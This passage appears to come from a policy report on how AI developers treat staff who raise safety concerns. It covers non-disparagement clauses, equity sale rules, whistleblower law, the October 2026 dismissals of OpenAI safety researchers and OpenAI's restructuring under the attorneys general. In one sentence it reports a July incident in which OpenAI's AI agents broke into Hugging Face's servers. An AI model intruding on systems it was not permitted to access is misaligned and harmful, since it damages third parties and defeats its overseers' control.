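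The LessWrong post lists the former policy researcher Gretchen Krueger among those who had never been subject to the agreement, so her public criticism on 22 May is not evidence that the release worked. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* had cited her criticism as a sign that people were now speaking out. Barnes's account is more useful. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not recall the financial threat ever affecting her decisions.

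Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle. A non-disparagement clause matters most when someone criticises a company using public information, because a duty of confidentiality already covers what they saw at work. The May release left that duty in place. Marta could now call OpenAI careless, but she still couldn't publish the test results that led her to think so. In June Kokotajlo and other insiders took their concerns further in the Right to Warn open letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to stop workers from speaking.

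Mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, stayed in force too. Piper wrote that Sutskever had one and that the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic probably did as well. Leaving these agreements in place is defensible, since each side gave something and might want to keep what it got, but they cover some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

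### Control over share sales

In its second report, Vox also asked OpenAI to commit to never excluding anyone from a sale for criticising it or refusing to sign a document. OpenAI answered only that former employees had been able to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked. In June it added that this applied to "eligible" people regardless of what they had signed. OpenAI did not say in either statement how much people could sell or who decided whether they were eligible.

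CNBC reported the sale rules on 11 June. OpenAI had changed most of them within two weeks, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| Rule | Earlier practice | June 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each person's sales | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff in at least two rounds | The same limit for everyone |
| Former staff at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers, with separate direct sales | Treated like other former staff |
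| Forced buy-outs at "fair market value" | Allowed at any time | OpenAI will not enforce the power and will revise its documents |
| More sellers than buyers can take | No published rule | Current staff sell first |
| Donating equity to charity | Rounds open to current staff, with no guarantee for former staff | Not mentioned |

These changes had a real drawback for OpenAI. It had to share financial information with every seller in a tender offer, including people who now worked for its rivals, and it had given this as a reason for the old rules. The new rules are easier to check than a promise about speech, because former employees can see whether they receive an offer and on what terms.

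The changes seem to have lasted. OpenAI's December 2024 share sale had looser rules for former employees, according to Fortune (2024), which noted that even Anthropic's founders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that the sale planned for the following summer also included former staff. OpenAI later let current and former employees donate equity as well, after years of frustration, according to Field's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

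Most of these changes were company policy, which was their weakness. The 2023 agreement let the holding company's manager choose who could sell, and the June document, as CNBC described it, did not rule out excluding critics. An employee with unsold equity therefore still had some reason to be careful about criticizing the company.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic also used such clauses. In mid-2024, LessWrong users asked whether the company had made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked there for six months in 2022, confirmed that he had signed one. The clause Nanda published barred both sides from disparaging each other, and another required both to keep the agreement's existence confidential.

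Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's. Nanda had no equity to lose and received a cash payment for signing. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him and, at his request, released him from both the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy requirement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that Anthropic had never tied these clauses to vested equity but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one could now say so. He wrote that Anthropic would keep its own promises under mutual agreements, but that people with concerns about their agreements could write to the company.

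That date is ten days after OpenAI promised to release its former employees from their contracts, and the timing suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own. The questions on LessWrong then probably led Anthropic to let former employees talk about their contracts. McCandlish did not promise to release everyone who had signed, so people who wanted more than that permission still had to ask.

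Non-disparagement clauses remain a risk for former employees of other developers. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an emergency arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, to stop promoting *Careless People*, her memoir of working there. Meta relied on such a clause in her 2017 severance agreement. The dispute did not concern AI or vested equity, and the order was only interim, but it shows that former employees cannot assume a company will never enforce these clauses.

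## Staff warnings, whistleblower complaints and dismissals

After May 2024, OpenAI's former employees could criticize the company, but a duty of confidentiality still stopped them from telling outsiders what they had seen there. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to let staff warn the public about dangers and, if nothing else had worked, reveal confidential information.

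### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to sign by name. Nobody signed as an employee of Meta or xAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

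The signatories argued that developers have a great deal of undisclosed information about the risks of their systems, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They wrote that until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable".

They thought ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Suppose Marta, the engineer with $3 million in vested units, had learned in early 2024 that her employer had skipped a test of whether its model could help people make biological weapons. No American law required the test, so she would have been reporting a lawful business decision, and the company could have treated her report as a breach of contract.

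The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
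4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for developers. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first, which gave companies a reason to build one. But a developer could reasonably object that the letter left open who decides that a process has failed. An employee who is sure she is right may decide it has failed the first time a manager disagrees with her, and the information she releases could help someone steal or misuse a model.

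OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Neither fully met the second principle, because both belonged to OpenAI. Altman sat on the committee at the time.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Because no agency regulated frontier AI, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments. They alleged that OpenAI's contracts were illegal, whether or not the risks those contracts kept secret broke any law. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging the agency to investigate.

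The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a). According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the rule prohibits anyone from doing anything to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule just by writing a contract that would discourage a reasonable employee from contacting SEC staff.

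The lawyers objected to four kinds of terms in OpenAI's agreements. They wrote that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also wrote that staff had to keep the agreements secret and waive the rewards that Congress created for people whose reports lead to penalties. The last charge fits the exit release that Vox published, in which departing employees gave up any money an agency might recover for them. That release let people give information to agencies, so the charge about consent presumably concerned other agreements, which the whistleblowers attached to their complaint but did not publish.

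In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, the law firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto says its whistleblower clients wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. They also wanted the company to have to tell all past and current employees about its violations and about their right to report to the agency. OpenAI had already begun to change its contracts, but that would not have protected it from a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over similar language, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording and contact the staff who had signed.

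Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades, helped make the complaint public. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that whistleblowers gave his office the letter to Gensler and that the office shared it with the Associated Press. On 19 and 29 July, his staff asked OpenAI for records. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He asked for answers within two weeks.

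The SEC has never announced action against OpenAI over the contracts. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, a second-hand account from a jobs site, says the agency responded to the complaint but that it was unclear whether an investigation had been opened. The SEC may have investigated and closed the case, since it does not usually announce investigations that end without charges.

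The SEC has since had new leaders, new priorities and a smaller workforce, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). But the new leadership still enforces the rule. In May 2026 the agency fined the retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting to it. The turnover alone therefore doesn't explain why nothing happened to OpenAI.

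The complaint had little direct effect that outsiders can see. OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in May, before the whistleblowers' letter. In July, the month the complaint became public, it wrote to current and former staff again to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity. The complaint, the senators who were questioning OpenAI that month, or both may have prompted that message.

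### Five senators and their twelve questions

On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment. They asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and remove any other terms that could punish critics, such as its power to exclude people from share sales. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did so itself.

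Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones, according to NDTV (2024). His reply put in writing, to members of Congress, what OpenAI had told its staff in May. The senators had asked about access to share sales, but Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer their question.

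The senators also asked about OpenAI's earlier promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. Kwon said OpenAI was keeping it. The promise, made in July 2023, applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years, and the company had since bought far more. OpenAI had announced the promise together with the new team that Sutskever and Leike led, but Kwon wrote that it had always covered safety work across the whole company. That breadth made it almost impossible for outsiders to check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

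Senator Warren and Representative Trahan sent OpenAI further questions about its whistleblower protections that August. OpenAI was not obliged to answer any of these letters, because individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to produce documents. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Grassley was in the Senate minority at the time.

### What the developers have promised their staff

Developers have gone furthest on the first principle. OpenAI gave the senators its assurance, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety framework not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic also promised that nobody would have to hide the existence of such a clause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a similar promise, and Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement clause against Wynn-Williams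 in 2025.

The five companies have made partial progress on the second principle. OpenAI has its hotline, and Anthropic's framework lets staff report breaches of the framework anonymously. Google and Meta have general ethics lines that also take complaints about issues like fraud or harassment. xAI says in its framework that employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. But none of the five seems to have offered what the letter asked for, an anonymous route to an independent body with the expertise to judge a technical warning.

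It is harder to check whether a company has the culture of open criticism that the third principle requires. Staff do criticise their employers. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) attributes researchers' influence partly to intense competition for talent, in which the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that angers them may lose them to a rival. But someone can sign a petition without revealing anything confidential, so a company's tolerance of petitions is weak evidence of how it would treat an employee who released test results.

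No developer has publicly accepted the fourth principle.

In the summer of 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign with other organisations to get developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Unless a policy is published, outsiders can't judge it, including engineers deciding which company to join. The groups also wanted figures on how the policies worked in practice, such as how many reports came in and what happened to them, since a company could publish a well-written policy that no employee dared to use.

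OpenAI was then the only one of the five that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did in October 2024. Outside pressure is the most likely reason, because OpenAI had been through a scandal over its contracts and a Senate inquiry into its treatment of whistleblowers, while the other four, which had no such scandal, had kept their policies private. Later changes are harder to credit to the campaign because new laws in California and Europe soon gave developers other reasons to write or revise their policies.

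### What reached the law

The whistleblower provisions of California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and close part of the gap that the Right to Warn letter described. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting it. These employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, but they don't have to show that the company broke a law. They can also report breaches of the statute itself.

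Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Only the attorney general can sue for the statute's penalties, but an employee can sue over retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

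The statute also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who finds a problem may have no claim. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To be protected, employees must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. For example, a safety tester who found in 2026 that her employer had skipped a test its framework promised could tell the attorney general, but the statute would not protect her if she told a reporter or an outside evaluator.

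European law gives workers more freedom in whom they tell. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest, which is close to the letter's fourth principle. The directive does not cover reports of lawful dangers, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous shortcut may well be a breach. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The directive would probably be of little use to an employee in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer under American law.

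The United States still has no federal equivalent. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the conduct. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and Whistleblower Network News, which published *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), still hosts a petition for Congress to pass it.

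### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

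OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said publicly what information was involved, who received it or which rules the three broke.

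OpenAI's statements to reporters differ slightly. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the mishandling, in NPR's words, "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that work was at least part of the case against them.

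Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they published on 8 October. They maintain that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information to the news site The Information for an article about a kind of model whose reasoning people would find harder to follow and check. They say the article harmed their own efforts to get developers to agree on limits to such models.

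Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave him no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
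- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni believes OpenAI punished them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Wang's account supports that explanation less directly than Korbak's does, because the reason she reports is unrelated to outside evaluators, though she argues that this reason was a pretext.

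In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He says the stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, but that OpenAI also told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure. Most of these details come from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi noted at the time in *OpenAI #8*.

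### What evidence would decide the dispute

It would help to first establish which rules were in force on the day each person shared information. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's account is much stronger if a written rule already prohibited what Korbak sent to METR, and much weaker if the rule came later or a manager had approved the messages.

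The messages would show whether he revealed anything METR had no right to see. METR has copies and knows the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, but it declined to comment to NPR. Wang's case should be the easiest to settle, because the mail server would show when she opened the message and the IT department should have a record of her request.

Even if all three broke a rule, the dismissals could still be retaliation, because a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove someone it already wanted gone. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. If it merely warned people who shared comparable material with business partners, the dismissals would look like retaliation. It would also help to know when the internal investigation began and who asked for it. An investigation that began with the leak to The Information might have turned up unrelated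 breaches, but one that began after a complaint about Korbak's or Balesni's safety work would be more suspicious.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. The three have given accounts specific enough for OpenAI to disprove if they are false, and OpenAI has given almost no details. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, so its silence proves little. If Korbak is right that OpenAI gave him no written reasons, that is harder to justify, because it could have given them privately.

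A lawsuit could make many of these records public, but California's new protections might not cover the central complaint, because messages to METR are not reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Balesni might have a better claim if he warned board members about a specific and substantial danger and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal.

Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show why voluntary oversight fails. OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord on outside auditors two days earlier. Koch and Scorah work with whistleblowers and Turner resigned from Google DeepMind, so they are not neutral, but the concern doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job after working with an evaluator, and hears no clear reason, may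 decide to tell the next evaluator less.

OpenAI said on X that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, NPR reports. One recommendation was that the company set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

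## Attorneys general and OpenAI's conversion

The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October 2026 had no power to enforce their requests. A year earlier, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, had much more leverage, because OpenAI could not safely turn its business into a more conventional company while they objected. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped its first plan and accepted 20 conditions on its second. Its investors still got most of what they wanted, and critics have argued ever since over whether the attorneys general settled for too little.

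### Why two state officials had a say

A charity has no owners. Its money and property have to serve the purpose written in its founding documents, so its directors can't share them out and should get a fair price for anything they sell. Shareholders can sue when the directors of an ordinary company waste its money, but a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous for courts to let each of them sue, since the charity might then spend its donations on lawyers. American states leave most enforcement to the attorney general. Courts usually don't let ordinary citizens sue, though a fellow director can, and sometimes so can a donor who gave money on particular terms.

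OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority came from a state charities statute, cited in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The statute makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business in California. OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco, so it had to satisfy both officials.

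OpenAI did not need a permit from either attorney general, but either could have sued to stop the restructuring or to undo it afterwards. Even a weak lawsuit would have been expensive, because half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on the restructuring.

A similar conversion took place in California in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business. State officials made it give more than $3 billion to new, independent health foundations. A CalMatters article carried by LAist describes that case as the precedent for what some of OpenAI's critics wanted.

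### The first plan and the retreat

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board managed it, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 for the first investors. If an early investor's $10 million grew to $1.5 billion, she could keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. Much of the profit would therefore belong to the nonprofit if AGI made OpenAI extremely profitable.

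Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI intended to change this arrangement. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, and would have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

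Most of the people who objected had no right to sue, so they wrote to the two officials who did. One group was EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, according to the AI policy organisation Encode. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, several unions supported the coalition's petition to Bonta, as did the California Endowment, one of the foundations created with Blue Cross's money. The coalition wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit.

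A second group, Not For Private Gain, cared more about who would control the technology. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from Encode and another nonprofit. In an open letter in April 2025, the group asked the attorneys general to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge of the business.

That same month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had cited that control when recruiting them. The judge rejected the brief, so it had no legal effect, but it was public and the attorneys general could read it.

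On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, and the caps on investors' profits would be removed. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again a week later about its remaining concerns.

The talks went on for almost six more months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and in September she and Bonta pressed OpenAI about the safety of children who use its chatbot. OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena several of its critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about their funding and any links to Musk.

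Bonta's office signed the memorandum of understanding (MoU) on 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

The comparison below draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

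| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No, directors would balance the two | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints PBC directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee | Part of the nonprofit's board from 2024 | No oversight role for the nonprofit | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release |
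| Majority of independent directors | Promised | Not required | Required, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not the nonprofit | Not the nonprofit, apart from its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
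| Attorneys general's oversight | Of the nonprofit, which ran everything | Almost none over the business | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |

The mission rule is the most unusual term. On safety and security, PBC directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission. Suppose testing a model for two more months would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding whether to delay. But they could probably consider shareholders' interests when deciding whether to spend $50 million lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

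The Foundation controls the PBC through special Class N shares. These give it the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, but the MoU does not describe its power to remove them as "sole". OpenAI's corporate charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. That would be hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation's percentage will fall, however, if OpenAI issues more shares to new investors.

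The Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

It is less clear which decisions need the committee's consent. The PBC had to give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The Foundation's board had set out the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Bonta's office was to receive the new contract between the PBC and the Foundation, so his officials, but not the public, can check whether OpenAI follows it.

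The term on independent directors is weaker because the PBC's board decides whether its own members qualify. More than half of the directors must be people from outside management with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board".

OpenAI had once promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but neither protection remains. The PBC did have to adopt the OpenAI Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

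The increase from $30 billion to $130 billion overstates what the nonprofit gained from the talks, because OpenAI's value also rose during 2025. At the October value of about $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage added between $35 billion and $85 billion.

In exchange, the Foundation lost its claim to profits above the caps. It received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. Whether this fairly compensates the Foundation for the lost profits depends on how rich OpenAI becomes,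 since the caps would have mattered most if it became extremely rich. Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be safer for the public.

Bonta and Jennings have a continuing role. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new PBC mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The notice gives him time to go to court, but he has no veto under the MoU. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over the MoU's terms, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

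### Who changed OpenAI's mind

Pressure from the attorneys general is the most likely cause of OpenAI's retreat in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice says the retreat followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. That account makes the officials look good, but OpenAI gave a similar one at the time and had no other obvious reason to give up a plan its investors preferred. The later conditions are easier to trace to the attorneys general because they appear in documents OpenAI needed before it could close the deal. Delaware law does not require a PBC to publish reports on its mission or to have a majority of independent directors, and OpenAI's first plan offered neither.

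The coalitions' part is harder to measure. The Economic Security Project, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, described the coalition as "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation in a press release, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta said in October 2025 that he had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in the spring of 2024 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The consumer group Public Citizen had asked him to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024, so outsiders may well have prompted him, though not necessarily this coalition, while Jennings acted on news reports.

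The coalitions probably had more influence on what the officials asked for. Not For Private Gain found that the final deal met many of the concerns in its May letter, though far from all. A state office that mostly polices ordinary charities would have had good reason to listen to people who knew how OpenAI's safety decisions worked. But both offices also had their own lawyers, and outsiders can't tell which conditions came from which letter without seeing the offices' drafts and correspondence.

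Musk's bid for OpenAI may have influenced the company more than his lawsuit did. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which made the reported figure of $30 billion difficult to defend. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The company was therefore considering stronger nonprofit rights almost three months before it retreated, partly to protect itself.

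Musk's lawsuit added to the uncertainty around the deal. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion while the case was pending but offered an early trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring before that trial, so the terms could not be the result of a court order won by Musk.

### What came out of Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, and he argued in a lawsuit that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. The suit failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, and the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

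The case still produced evidence that the coalitions could not have obtained themselves, much of it about conflicts of interest. A court filing showed that Altman had more than $2 billion invested in companies that dealt with OpenAI, including a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company negotiating to sell OpenAI power. About two months after the MoU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Such investments are a reason to ask who approved the contracts, though they don't prove that the contracts were bad for OpenAI.

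EyesOnOpenAI also thought that text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives cast doubt on whether OpenAI had chosen its board independently of Microsoft, its largest corporate investor. On 6 May, during the trial, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. It later asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract too, Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

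The coalition also said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. He had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material to his review, so proof of such an omission could release him from his promise. He has not publicly said that the trial produced such proof.

### The first year under the agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the commitments, combining the California and Delaware terms into 20 entries. It counted five as met, including those on the location of OpenAI's headquarters and the publication of its Charter. It presumed that OpenAI was complying with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. Outsiders could thus confirm only a quarter of the commitments, and they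 knew nothing about what happened in the meetings with the attorneys general.

Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial is the best evidence that the safety terms have some force. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. But Not For Private Gain could not find that he had named the models or explained the committee's concerns, and some of the delays may predate the MoU.

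The committee seems to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was explaining why the nonprofit had no safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its whole role, but his testimony is hard to reconcile with a structure that gives the nonprofit final authority over safety.

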